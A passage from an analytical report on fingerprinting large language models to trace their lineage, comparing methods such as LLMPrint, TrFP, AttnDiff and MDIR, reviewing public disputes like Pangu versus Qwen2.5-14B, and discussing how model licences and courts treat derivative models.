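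Wu and colleagues base their main results on predictions read out two layers before the end of the model, which requires the weights. The final outputs worked slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.90 instead of 0.86 for telling pairs in the same family from other pairs. But an online service may add its own formatting to every query, which can change the outputs. When Wu and colleagues queried DeepSeek-V3 through its API, they had to put the prompts for all the other models into chat format too.

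### LLMPrint: near ties between two words

Ordinary questions have answers that many models share. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, therefore search for prompts on which a model's choice is almost arbitrary. Their method, LLMPrint, uses 300 pairs of words from the same category, such as two animals. For each pair, it looks for a prompt that makes the base model nearly indifferent between the two words. If Δ is the model's score for the first word minus its score for the second, the search minimises

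log(1 + e^(−Δ)) + 0.5|Δ|,

plus a penalty if all other tokens together become more likely than the first word. The first term favours the first word, and the second keeps the margin small. With these weights the sum is lowest at Δ = 0, an exact tie. Small details of the weights decide which word wins a near tie, so a derivative is likely to inherit many of the base's choices, and an unrelated model has no particular reason to make the same ones.

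The verifier counts how many of the 300 choices the suspect shares with the base, and flags the suspect as a derivative if the count is more than 1.64 standard deviations above the average for 13 unrelated models. The threshold has to be calibrated on real models because, as Hu and colleagues report, unrelated models disagreed with the base on 86% of pairs on average, rather than the 50% expected from random choices. Derivatives disagreed on 40% on average.

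They tested 463 fine-tuned or otherwise post-trained variants of five base models, along with 230 quantised ones. For each base, the suspects from the other four served as unrelated models.

| Access to the suspect | Derivatives detected | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 87.5–96.7% | 0.6% |
| Text only, 100 samples per prompt | 81.2–98.4% | 1.5% |

The ranges cover the five bases and both kinds of variant. LLMPrint also detected 64 of 70 merges that included Llama 3 8B. These are good results for a method that needs no access to the suspect's weights, although the text-only version takes 30,000 queries. Doubling the samples per prompt should make each measured choice more accurate, but in one test it raised the false positive rate to 9.3%, so the threshold may leave little margin against false positives.

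The hundreds of unrelated suspects represent only a few separate training runs, because most are variants of the same base models. The test also doesn't include independent models trained on identical data, the case where TokenPrint's scores were highest. Such models may well differ in their arbitrary choices, but that needs testing.

Hu and colleagues attribute the missed derivatives to damage from later training, since these models had lost accuracy on standard benchmarks. This explanation fits the Mistral variants, whose largest drops averaged about 20 percentage points. But with text-only access, the average for each of the other four base models was below 9 points, so some of the missed models were probably still useful.

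### Activity inside the model

A verifier with the suspect's weights can also record its internal activations, but these can be similar in independent models too. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared seven unrelated models using CKA, the measure behind REEF. With 200 texts and a width of 8,192, ordinary CKA scores two sets of random numbers at 0.976, so they used the unbiased version, as AWM does. The seven models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80. When random weights replaced the trained ones, the average similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training accounts for much of the resemblance.

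Their own method, TrFP, measures how the residual stream changes from layer to layer. If h is the stream before a layer and h′ the stream after it, the first measurement is

ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖,

the size of the layer's update relative to its input. The second is the change in ρ since the previous layer, and the third is the distance between h′ and the stream's starting value. TrFP takes these three numbers for 200 prompts, subtracts each layer's average so that only differences between prompts count, and compares two models by cosine similarity.

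Tang and colleagues tested 14 source models against 56 candidates. Related pairs scored 0.887 on average and unrelated pairs 0.248, and a threshold of 0.5 classified every pair correctly. Llemma, despite long further training, scored 0.9995 against Llama 2. The 672 unrelated pairs come from only seven families, so they amount to about 21 independent comparisons.

*ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's attention shifts when one word changes the meaning of a sentence. One of its 60 prompt pairs contrasts parallel lines that "never intersect" with lines that "always intersect". For each attention head, the method subtracts one prompt's attention weights from the other's and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference. It then compares these values between models using CKA. Code Llama and Llemma both score about 0.99 against Llama 2, while a comparison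 of output scores gives 0.78 for Code Llama and 0.64 for Llemma.

Two groups report very different results for AttnDiff on unrelated models. Its developers report similarities below about 0.23 for unrelated models in their main comparisons. When Tang and colleagues ran the method with their own 60 prompt pairs, unrelated models averaged 0.751, and a threshold of 0.5 rejected only 28.6% of them. The choice of prompts may explain part of the gap. Some unrelated models also scored high in the developers' larger test. At a threshold of 0.25, the developers detected all 36 derivatives but misclassified 8 of the 33 unrelated models, and at 0.90 they had no false positives but missed 8 derivatives. A verifier would have to calibrate the threshold on the prompts it uses.

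Two other methods use specific patterns in the activations. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, subtract a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. The difference, called a refusal vector, points in the direction associated with declining a request. They matched all 76 derivatives they tested to the correct family out of six, and independent models had similarities near zero.

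*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of stream coordinates that are active together, which it calls functional networks. The score is the highest correlation between the activity of any group in one model and any group in the other when both are given the same text. The chat version of Llama 2 scores 0.60 against Vicuna 1.5 and 0.30 against the unrelated Amber. But the 7B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5 score 0.54 against each other, and models of different sizes from one developer needn't share any weights. The score therefore seems to reflect similarity within a model family more than whether one model was derived from the other.

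#### Which disguises these fingerprints withstand

Some "behavioural" fingerprints depend on the model's internal coordinates, so they may not withstand function-preserving changes. The last column follows from the algebra of a rotated residual stream.

| Fingerprint | Changes tested | Effect of rotating the stream |
|---|---|---|
| TrFP | Reordering of hidden units, attention dimensions and the stream | None |
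| AttnDiff | The same, in tests by Tang and colleagues | None |
| Refusal vector | None | Similarity falls to about zero |
| Functional networks | Reordering, with and without scaling | A match is no longer guaranteed |

TrFP and AttnDiff both kept similarities of at least 0.996 when the weights were reordered. TrFP uses only lengths, which rotation doesn't change. AttnDiff uses attention weights, which also stay the same, and CKA ignores the order of the heads.

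A refusal vector, by contrast, has one entry for each stream coordinate, so rotating the stream rotates the vector. This also suggests why independent models score near zero, since they may represent refusal similarly but in unrelated coordinates. The verifier would have to align the two models before comparing their vectors. Functional networks survive reordering because the same coordinates stay together, but a dense rotation mixes every coordinate with all the others.

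### Training against the test

Someone who can't hide a model by rearranging its weights could instead train it to score differently on the test. Three of these groups tried this attack against their own methods, and the results depended mainly on what the suspect model's developer knew.

Tang and colleagues trained versions of Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B to look unrelated to the originals under TrFP. The simulated developer knew the whole method but had to use its own test inputs. On those inputs, similarity fell almost to −1, the lowest possible value. On the owner's private inputs, which came from a different dataset, it stayed above the threshold of 0.5 throughout 1,000 training steps. Training harder against the test lowered similarity on the private inputs only a little more and damaged the models.

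The AttnDiff experiment used one pair of Gemma 2 models and 96 training steps. The simulated developer saw between 12 and 48 of the owner's 60 prompt pairs. Similarity on the leaked pairs fell from 0.992 to as low as 0.738, while on a fresh set of pairs it never fell below 0.988. The 0.738 is about the average that Tang and colleagues found for unrelated models, so a developer with leaked prompts could hide a derivative completely. Zhang and colleagues point out that their training didn't target the final similarity score directly, so a stronger attempt might also succeed on fresh prompts.

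For LLMPrint, Hu and colleagues used variants of Llama 3 8B that the method had already detected.

| What the suspect's developer knows | Derivatives still detected |
|---|---|
| The exact prompts and word pairs | 0% |
| The settings and the prompts' fixed opening instruction, but not the word pairs | 16.7% |
| Only the general method | 96.7% |

In the middle row, keeping the word pairs secret protected only one derivative in six when the rest of the recipe was known, which doesn't support the paper's description of LLMPrint as strongly robust. The paper publishes the settings and the opening instruction, so a verifier who uses them unchanged may have only this weaker protection. Choosing new ones and keeping them private too would be safer.

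Xu and Sheng say they haven't tested refusal vectors against this kind of targeted training. They did test two models whose makers had removed the effect of safety training to stop the models refusing requests, not to hide their origin. Similarity to the original fell to about 0.5, still well above that of unrelated models.

### Secret inputs and public verification

An owner who relies on these tests should keep the inputs private and replace any that leak. Zhang and colleagues recommend holding prompts in reserve. Replacing AttnDiff's prompts requires no training, because the verifier only has to run both models on the new ones.

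Keeping the test inputs secret makes the result hard for others to check. If the owner publishes only a score, outsiders have to trust that the owner ran the test correctly and didn't pick the inputs that gave the answer it wanted. Publishing the inputs would let others repeat the test, but developers could then train later suspects to evade it. Weight comparisons mostly avoid this problem, because anyone with both checkpoints can repeat them.

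One partial solution is for the owner to publish a cryptographic hash of the inputs before it has had any chance to try inputs on the suspect, then reveal them after the test. Others could then confirm that the owner hadn't changed the inputs. The owner would need a new set for the next case.

Xu and Sheng propose having a trusted third party hold the private fingerprints and compare them in a dispute. They also propose zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove that it computed a fingerprint correctly from its weights without revealing those weights. Neither proposal is a working system yet. An open-weight parent's weights are already public, so only the test inputs and perhaps the suspect's weights need protection. A proof about a set of weights also wouldn't show that an online service runs them.

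### What distillation leaves behind

A distilled student that started from fresh weights inherited none from its teacher, so comparing weights can't trace it. A student that learns to copy individual layers, as in the retrained-layer tests, may be an exception. Otherwise, any trace must be in the student's behaviour, but a model trained on similar data can resemble the teacher just as closely without being derived from it.

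Developers also use "distillation" for models that inherit weights from a model other than the teacher. DeepSeek's R1 distillations began as Qwen and Llama models, so R1-Distill-Llama-8B is both a derivative of Llama 3.1 8B and a student of DeepSeek. Xu and Sheng found that its refusal vector was less similar to those of most other Llama derivatives, and suggest that distillation doesn't preserve the original parameters. But this model started from Llama's parameters, so heavy further training is a better explanation.

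FuseLLM-7B, the Llama 2 derivative trained to imitate OpenLLaMA and MPT, shows how hard it is to recognise imitation. AttnDiff gives it a similarity of 0.996 to Llama 2 and about 0.79 to each model it imitated. Since unrelated models averaged 0.751 in Tang and colleagues' tests, 0.79 is weak evidence of imitation.

Wu and colleagues tested for a teacher's influence more directly, by measuring how often each of 13 models had the same most likely first token as DeepSeek-V3, which they treat as the teacher of the R1 distillations. R1-Distill-Llama-8B matched on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for Llama 3.1 8B. That suggests the student became more like its teacher, although with only one pair, we can't rule out that other post-training would have had the same effect.

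The distilled students didn't stand out as a group (p = 0.13). Two of them matched DeepSeek-V3 on 85% of prompts, but so did InternLM, which isn't one of its students. Two Qwen3 models matched on 86%. A developer who suspects distillation would therefore need evidence from outside the models, such as records of who queried the teacher and how much output they collected.

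## Public disputes over where a model came from

Researchers usually test lineage methods on models with a documented history. In a real dispute, outsiders don't know the answer beforehand, and the suspected developer may hold records they can't see. Four disputes between 2024 and 2026 involved lineage evidence. In three, the developers admitted the link. In the fourth, Huawei denied that its Pangu Pro MoE came from another company's model, but a later comparison of the weights indicates that it did.

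### Miqu-70B

In January 2024 an anonymous user published a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu, and people who tried it suspected it had leaked from Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantised copy of an old Mistral model. He added that Mistral had retrained this model from Llama 2.

Mistral had settled the question of Miqu's ancestry before anyone published a statistical test. Zhu and colleagues later linked Miqu to Llama 2 70B by its weights, but because the answer was already known, their result is more useful as a check on their test than as evidence about Miqu. The check was fairly demanding, since Mistral's retraining and the quantisation had both changed the weights.

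The result also suggests that nobody had rearranged Miqu's weights, because this version of the test misses models with shuffled hidden units or a rotated residual stream.

### Llama3-V

In 2024, a student group at Stanford released Llama3-V, a model for images and text. That June, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub accused the project of taking work from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The most striking evidence was that both models could read rare ancient Chinese inscriptions. Two of Llama3-V's authors apologised and withdrew the model.

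In the first version of *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (MDIR), Ruichong Zhang (2025) compares this evidence to a planted key. A developer who wants to recognise its model later can add random key-value pairs to the training data, such as the key 396f4b37 with the value 586a99. A model that has never seen the pair has one chance in 16⁶, or about 17 million, of guessing the six-character value. In the Llama3-V case, the inscriptions acted as keys and the corresponding modern characters as values. The inscriptions worked as keys because other developers were unlikely to have trained a model to read them.

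This kind of evidence doesn't depend on how the weights are arranged. But a model trained on MiniCPM's answers could acquire the same skill without inheriting any weights, and any suitably trained model would read the inscription correctly. Shared mistakes would be stronger evidence, since the inscription itself doesn't explain them. Zhang also points out that outsiders rarely know what is in a developer's training data, so in most disputes only the original developer could choose good keys.

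### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture of experts with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub that linked Pangu to Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Xinyue Zhang (2025) reported on the news site TMTPost that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, the version by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), lists six names and states that the work had no outside funding. The Decoder reported that the analysis had disappeared from GitHub but was still in the Wayback Machine's web archive.

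An accuser's anonymity matters less here than it would if the case depended on testimony, because both models' weights are public and anyone can repeat the measurement.

#### The standard-deviation fingerprint

Yoon and colleagues compute the standard deviation of the entries in each attention layer's query, key, value and output matrices. The values for each kind of matrix form a curve from the first layer to the last. The researchers then calculate the correlation between the two models' curves. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its curves by linear interpolation.

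They also rescale every curve to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This doesn't change the result, because correlation doesn't depend on the curves' means or scales.

For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B the correlations were

- query: 0.867
- key: 0.928
- value: 0.939
- output: 0.973

with an average of 0.927. Across twelve models from several developers, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

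Yoon and colleagues also compared known derivatives with their parents, including Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba upcycled from a smaller dense model. The curves of parent and derivative stayed close together. In the feed-forward blocks, Pangu's curves again followed those of Qwen2.5-14B, while those of another Qwen model, Qwen2-57B-A14B, were clearly different. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had upcycled Qwen2.5-14B into a mixture of experts and then trained it further.

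#### Why independent models can have similar curves

Correlations between smooth curves are often high, so a correlation of 0.927 is less conclusive than it sounds. Suppose the standard deviations in one model's four layers are in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 4 and those in an unrelated model are in the proportions 1, 3, 4, 8. The two sequences share only an upward trend, but their correlation is 0.96. A real model has dozens of layers, but they aren't dozens of independent observations if neighbouring layers have similar values. Common training recipes could easily produce similar trends, which would explain why most unrelated pairs in the comparison correlate at well above zero.

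The controls also leave only a small margin, since the highest correlation within the Qwen family was about 0.9, just below Pangu's 0.927. Some of those Qwen models may share weights, so the 0.9 figure doesn't prove that unrelated models can correlate this strongly by chance. Zhang, for example, found a strong link between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Without knowing which Qwen models are related, one can't use the family as either a positive or a negative control.

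Zeng and colleagues warn that this type of statistic may produce false positives. In their test, the scores of unrelated models were so widely spread that even derivatives that had gone through only reinforcement learning, which hardly changed their curves, were on average just 1.54 standard deviations from the mean of unrelated pairs. A perfect correlation can't be much further out. The fingerprint still detected most of the upcycled models, so a very high correlation is a good reason to look closer.

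On their repository page, HonestAGI's *LLM Fingerprint*, the accusers conceded that some models overlap in their value and output matrices, but argued that Pangu showed too many coincidences at once. Pangu's two highest correlations are on those matrices. The paper treats the output-matrix figure of 0.973 as particularly significant because further training usually changes those matrices more. The overlap between models is a weaker objection to the query and key results, 0.867 and 0.928, but these aren't separate pieces of evidence, because one training recipe shapes all four curves.

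One of the paper's arguments is circular. According to Huawei's technical report, Pangu was trained on 13 trillion tokens. Yoon and colleagues take Pangu's resemblance to Qwen as proof that their fingerprint withstands training on that scale. That follows only if Pangu descends from Qwen, which is what the fingerprint was supposed to establish. The paper's results on documented derivatives are better evidence, although it presents them mainly as curves rather than as correlations that could be compared with 0.927.

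#### How a disguise would affect the curves

Reordering the rows or columns of a matrix doesn't change the standard deviation of its entries. Rotating the matrix hardly changes it, because a rotation preserves the sum of the squared entries and their average is usually close to zero. The fingerprint therefore still works after some attempts to hide a model's origin that would defeat a direct comparison of the weights.

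Yoon and colleagues go further and call it robust to linear projection, which isn't true in general. Doubling a layer's query matrix and halving its key matrix leaves all their dot products the same, but raises the query curve at that layer and lowers the key curve. Someone can also move a constant factor from the norm gain into the query, key and value matrices. By choosing different factors for each layer, they could bend the curves into almost any shape without affecting the outputs. Multiplying each layer's query deviation by its key deviation would cancel the first change, and multiplying the gains into the matrices beforehand would cancel the second.

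#### Biases, norm gains and a copyright notice

HonestAGI's repository page also reports agreement in the attention biases and in the gains of the attention normalisation. Gains need particular care. They are often all positive and of similar size, so two vectors of gains point in roughly the same direction whatever their origin. If the entries of two independent vectors have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected cosine similarity is about

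1/(1 + 0.2²) = 0.96.

Subtracting each vector's mean first would reduce the similarity to about zero. A high cosine similarity between norm gains therefore suggests common ancestry only if it remains high after that subtraction or clearly exceeds the similarity between independent models.

The other clue was in Huawei's code. Xinyue Zhang reported that it still contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This is good evidence that Huawei reused code from Qwen, but code and weights are separate files. A developer can use another company's code for a model architecture, fill the matrices with random numbers and train a model that shares no weights with the original.

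#### Huawei's denial

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed the model, replied on 5 July that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, 2025, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*). The lab pointed to innovations in the architecture and described Pangu as the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. According to Yicai Global, it also said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards.

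The last point accounts for the copyright notice. The others don't bear directly on the weights. A company can design a new way of routing tokens to experts and still fill those experts with copies of another model's feed-forward blocks, and it can train inherited weights on its own chips. Only the claim that the model didn't start from anyone else's weights contradicts the accusation, and it can be tested. Huawei could publish the initial weights or early checkpoints, along with enough of the training record for others to confirm that these belong to the same run.

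#### What MDIR found

Zhang compared the two models in August 2025 using MDIR, which estimates the rotation between two embedding matrices and measures how close that rotation is to a permutation. The tokenizers differ but share 101,486 tokens, about two-thirds of each vocabulary and far more than the 5,120 the method needs at this width.

The resulting trace was 3,862 out of a possible 5,120. Under MDIR's null hypothesis, a trace above about 278 is significant. Zhang reports a p-value of 10^−3,222,373, and similarly small values for the attention matrices and for the expert that processes every token.

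That exponent can't be taken literally, because training with Adam doesn't quite meet the test's assumptions. Zhang also warns that, in a bad case, rounding error could mean the trace is only half the size required for the stated significance. But with a trace of 1,931, the formula would still give about 10^−793,000.

Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B match more closely than the models in a documented case of upcycling. Alibaba openly upcycled a smaller Qwen model into Qwen1.5-MoE, and Zhang and Goldstein later reported a p-value of 10^−361,049 for that pair. At their width of 2,048, this corresponds to a trace of about 1,300, or 63% of the maximum, compared with 75% for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B. Zhang found no significant relation between DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, even though their architectures are similar.

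A one-to-one match between thousands of stream coordinates is much better evidence than the standard-deviation curves. Similar training recipes could give two models similar variation in each layer, but there is no obvious way for them to produce such a match. A shared random seed could, but it would be hard to explain why models from separate companies had the same one.

The test is symmetric, so Zhang used the release dates to decide which model was derived from the other. Pangu came out about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B, and Zhang concluded that Huawei had reused Qwen's weights. The source could also be a close relative of Qwen2.5-14B, such as one of its fine-tunes. Either source would contradict Huawei's account. Huawei's denial and Zhang's measurement can't easily both be right, and the dispute lacks a record of Pangu's early training that could settle it.

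#### Signs of reordering

MDIR's results also suggest that someone had rearranged the weights. When a derivative keeps its parent's coordinates, the large entries of the estimated rotation are on the diagonal. For Pangu and Qwen, Zhang reports barely visible dots on an almost white background and describes the estimated rotations as nearly permutation matrices. The paper lists the case under "comprehensive obfuscation".

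Zhang's plots show only the first 512 rows and columns of each matrix. Without reordering, the embedding plot should contain a line of up to 512 large entries. After a random reordering, only one match in ten would fall inside the plotted corner, leaving about 51 scattered dots. Zhang's description fits a random reordering, but this is an inference from a plot, and a published list of the matched coordinates would be more convincing.

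Reordering the weights would not have changed their standard deviations, which may be why this crude statistic identified the right pair of models when a more precise entry-by-entry comparison would have missed it.

Upcycling doesn't require reordering the stream, and Zhang and Goldstein saw no sign of reordering in the Qwen model that Alibaba upcycled. An explanation from Huawei of any step that reorders the stream would therefore be relevant evidence. Reordering wouldn't prove that Huawei meant to hide anything.

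### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In the March 2026 dispute over Cursor's coding model, a developer found Kimi's model ID in an outgoing request, and Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. The dispute involved no measurement of weights or behaviour.

An ID isn't proof by itself, because a company could leave an old label in its software after switching models, or send some requests to one model and the rest to another. In this case the confirmation removed the doubt.

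### Which evidence persuaded people

| Suspect and source | Main evidence | Developer's response | Had someone rearranged the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miqu-70B, from Llama 2 70B | Mistral's statement, later a rank test on the weights | Confirmed | No sign of it |
| Llama3-V, from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 | Ability to read rare inscriptions | Apology and withdrawal | Unknown |
| Pangu Pro MoE, from Qwen2.5-14B | Standard-deviation curves, later MDIR | Denied | Probably, by reordering |
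| Composer 2, from Kimi K2.5 | Model ID in a request | Confirmed | Unknown |

None of the three admissions depended on a weight comparison. In the Llama3-V and Composer 2 cases, the accusers had found something specific to one model that a non-specialist could understand at once. The developers would have found it awkward to explain an unusual skill or a competitor's model ID as a coincidence. Mistral spoke for a different reason, to explain a leak of its own model.

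The Pangu accusers began with a property that every transformer has, so they had to argue that the resemblance between these two models was too close to be accidental. That made the claim easy to dismiss, even though MDIR later supported it. Being right about this pair doesn't validate their statistic, because a high correlation between two other models still wouldn't show that one came from the other.

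Models that share no weights can also have similar architectures, borrowed code, norm gains or activations, which REEF compares, so these resemblances can mislead. An accuser who relies on any of them should publish the same measurement for independent models of similar architecture and size, and say how many pairs they compared before choosing the suspect one.

### How common disguises have been

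Only one of the four disputes shows signs of rearranged weights. Miqu's weights were evidently still in their original order, and for Llama3-V and Composer 2 the deciding evidence came from outside the weights. Four cases are far too few to estimate how often weights are rearranged, but they fit what Zhang and Goldstein found across many more models, almost none of which had changes inside the attention heads.

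Public disputes, like the benchmarks, probably understate how often people try to hide a model's origin, because a dispute begins only after someone notices a resemblance.

Comparing the weights entry by entry is still a sensible first step for someone who has both checkpoints. But if someone did reorder Pangu's coordinates, this comparison would have shown no relation between the models until their weights were aligned.

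## Using lineage evidence for licences and regulation

A finding that one model descends from another matters legally only if that descent creates a duty for someone. Most such duties come from the parent's licence. Licences differ in what they require of a derivative's publisher, and some also cover models that share no weights with the parent.

### What the licences require

Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), anyone who distributes a derivative, or offers a product or service containing one, must prominently display "Built with Llama". If the result is an AI model that other people can use, its name must begin with "Llama". Anyone who passes on the weights must include the licence. A company that fine-tunes Llama 3.2, shuffles the hidden units and publishes the model under a name of its own therefore breaches several terms. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*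 keeps the naming rule.

The naming rule also applies to models trained on Llama's outputs. A distilled model can therefore be required to carry the Llama name even though it inherited no weights, and comparing weights would not reveal a breach. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences restricted the use of outputs to train other models, but Meta has allowed it with attribution since Llama 3.1.

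"Descended from Llama" is too vague to identify the licence. Meta pruned Llama 3.2 3B from Llama 3.1 8B, so a fine-tune of the smaller model will match both. If a suspect model has 28 layers and lacks exactly the four that Meta removed, it very probably came from Llama 3.2 3B.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* apply to the Gemma models released before Gemma 4. They count a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly as a derivative. Anyone who publishes a derivative must include Google's use restrictions in their own terms as an "enforceable provision". If they hide that the model derives from Gemma, later users won't be told which uses Google prohibits.

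In its *Gemma model variant naming & attribution guidelines*, Google asks developers not to use "gemma" as part of a model's name, and to put it later in the repository path or in the description. So a missing parent name means something different for a Gemma derivative than for a Llama derivative.

Both companies have since released models on looser terms. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced new models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reported that Meta chose the same licence for a 30-billion-parameter model. The *Apache 2.0 License* requires anyone who redistributes a derivative to include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing attribution notices, but it lets them rename the model and sell it. A concealed derivative of Gemma 4 therefore breaches only the notice terms. The MIT licence requires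 only a copyright and permission notice in "all copies or substantial portions".

Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* for Kimi K2 adds a condition to the MIT licence. Products that use the model or a derivative of it must prominently display "Kimi K2" if they have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that Moonshot dropped the name "modified MIT" for the K3 licence and added a clause for companies that sell access to models.

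That clause, in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* licence, requires a separate agreement if such a company and its affiliates earn more than $20 million over any 12 months. The display rule still counts revenue by the month. A company that sells model access and earns $5 million a month would therefore need an agreement, but it wouldn't have to display the name unless it had over 100 million users. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*, almost all cloud platforms reselling models already exceed the annual figure. Moonshot exempts internal use and use through its certified partners, so two companies running the same derivative can have different duties.

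| Licence | Main duties of a derivative's publisher | Applies if the weights stay on the company's servers? | Applies to a student trained only on outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Licence copy, "Built with Llama", name beginning with "Llama" | Yes | Yes, for the name |
| Gemma terms | Pass on the terms and use restrictions, mark changed files | Yes | Yes, if it was made to perform similarly |
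| Kimi K3 | Notice in copies; name display or separate agreement for large companies | Yes, above the thresholds | Not addressed |
| Apache 2.0 | Licence copy, change notices, existing attributions | No | Not addressed |
| MIT | Copyright and permission notice | No | Not addressed |

Proving a model's ancestry may not establish a licence breach. For example, a company that runs a disguised fine-tune of Gemma 4 on its own servers, without giving anyone the files, probably doesn't breach Apache 2.0.

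In other cases, the licensor has to prove little more than descent. The Llama 4 use policy, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, grants no licence to the multimodal models to people domiciled in the European Union or companies with their principal place of business there. If such a company publishes a derivative of one of these models, it never had permission, so Meta wouldn't need to show that a notice was missing.

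### Why rearranging the weights doesn't end a duty

The duties in these licences cover modified versions regardless of how closely the weights match the original, and a model with reordered hidden units is a modified version. Reordering can add a duty, because Apache 2.0 and the Gemma terms both require a notice on changed files. The developer also had to use the original weights to produce the rearranged ones, and under Meta's and Google's terms, use counts as acceptance.

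A defendant has a better argument under copyright, which protects expression but not function. A dense rotation with new gains changes almost every number in the file, and the clearest remaining similarity is what the model computes, so the defendant could argue that it took only the function.

The best argument for treating rearranged weights as a copy is an analogy with encryption. An encrypted copy of a novel has no visible text in common with the original, but it is still a copy because someone with the key can restore it. A verifier can likewise undo a permutation or rotation. This argument favours methods that align the weights over methods that compare behaviour or spectra. After alignment, an expert can put the two models' matrices side by side, which is easier for a judge to assess than a similarity score.

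Partial inheritance leaves more room for dispute. The MIT licence doesn't define a "substantial portion", so it is unclear whether a merge in which one parent has a 20% share, or a model that reuses a few layers, contains one. A verifier can estimate the share, but a court would have to decide whether it is substantial.

### What a claimant has to prove besides ancestry

The claimant first needs to show that the defendant infringed a right or broke a contract. Whether copyright covers weights is debatable. A developer makes creative choices about architecture, data and training, but an optimiser sets the individual numbers, and US copyright law requires a human author. Meta's licence does not depend on the answer, because it grants permission under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights". Meta and Moonshot also claim copyright in printed notices, but a notice does not prove that the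 right exists.

Whether copyright protects model weights matters more for some licences than others. MIT and Apache 2.0 grant permission on certain conditions, and a user who needs no permission can ignore them. Meta and Google wrote their terms as agreements that people accept by using the model, so they have a contract claim even if copyright doesn't apply. In the United States, that claim may fail because federal copyright law displaces some state-law claims that are essentially about copying.

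In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the attribution terms of a free software licence were conditions of the permission to copy, so breaking them could be copyright infringement and not merely a breach of contract. The case concerned source code written by people, so applying it to a missing attribution for model weights would first require showing that copyright protects the weights.

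A developer whose unreleased model leaks, as Mistral's did, might also claim that someone took a trade secret, but the developer of an open-weight model can't make that claim about weights it published.

#### Who is bound

Suppose company A publishes a model, company B rearranges the weights and uploads them as its own work, and company C downloads B's version in good faith. A test would link C's copy to A's model as strongly as it links B's. But C never saw A's terms, and contract law generally requires some notice of the terms before using the model can count as agreeing to them. Under United States copyright law, however, an infringer can be liable without knowing that the material was copied, although innocence can reduce the damages.

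The rearrangement can show which route the weights took. If B put the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream in a random order, C's model inherits that order. Aligning C's model with A's then recovers the same permutation as aligning B's with A's. The chance that two companies independently picked the same order is one in 4,096 factorial, so the match would be very strong evidence that C's weights came through B's version. C could use this in its defence, although it wouldn't show what C knew.

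The claimant must also establish who copied from whom, which a symmetric test can't do, and that the defendant lacked permission. Moonshot described Cursor's use of Kimi as an authorised partnership. Proving that Cursor's Composer 2 was derived from Kimi would not, on its own, have shown a breach, so it is sensible to ask about a separate agreement before accusing anyone.

#### What the claimant can get

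Meta may terminate the licence of a developer who breaches it, and the developer must then delete the Llama Materials and stop using them. Google's terms expressly require derivatives to be deleted too. Meta's terms refer to Llama 3.2 and "any portion thereof", but also say that developers own the derivatives they make. A developer in breach might therefore have to delete a heavily retrained model only if it still contains a portion of Llama.

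Damages are harder to claim when the parent model was free. A missing Apache notice may have caused Google no financial loss that a court can measure, and the practical remedy is to add the notice. Moonshot could calculate its loss more easily if a large reseller had avoided a paid agreement. The licences also differ on where to sue. Meta and Google name California courts in their terms, whereas Moonshot's K3 licence names neither a court nor a governing law.

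### Getting access to the weights

If the suspect model is on a public repository, the verifier should immediately download every file, note the date and record the hashes, because the publisher can replace or delete the files. Large models need a lot of storage (Willison reports that the K3 weights take up 1.56 terabytes), but most weight tests, including AWM, need only part of a model.

When the suspect model is available only as a service, a claimant can ask a court to order disclosure. The claimant usually has to present a plausible claim first, and evidence from outputs can help with this. A match in LLMPrint or a model ID left in a request may be too weak to prove descent but strong enough to justify an inspection. The court can limit the inspection to independent experts working on a secured computer, as courts already do with valuable source code.

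The parties could also agree on a trusted examiner without going to court. The examiner would run code that both sides had accepted and publish the scores.

An examiner may not need the whole model. In Llama 2 7B, the embeddings and the first layer together hold about 5% of the weights and are enough to run Zhu and colleagues' robust test on that layer's feed-forward block. A positive result would be informative, but a negative one would not clear the suspect model, because the developer could have retrained the first layer or taken only later layers from the parent. The examiner should therefore be free to ask for more layers.

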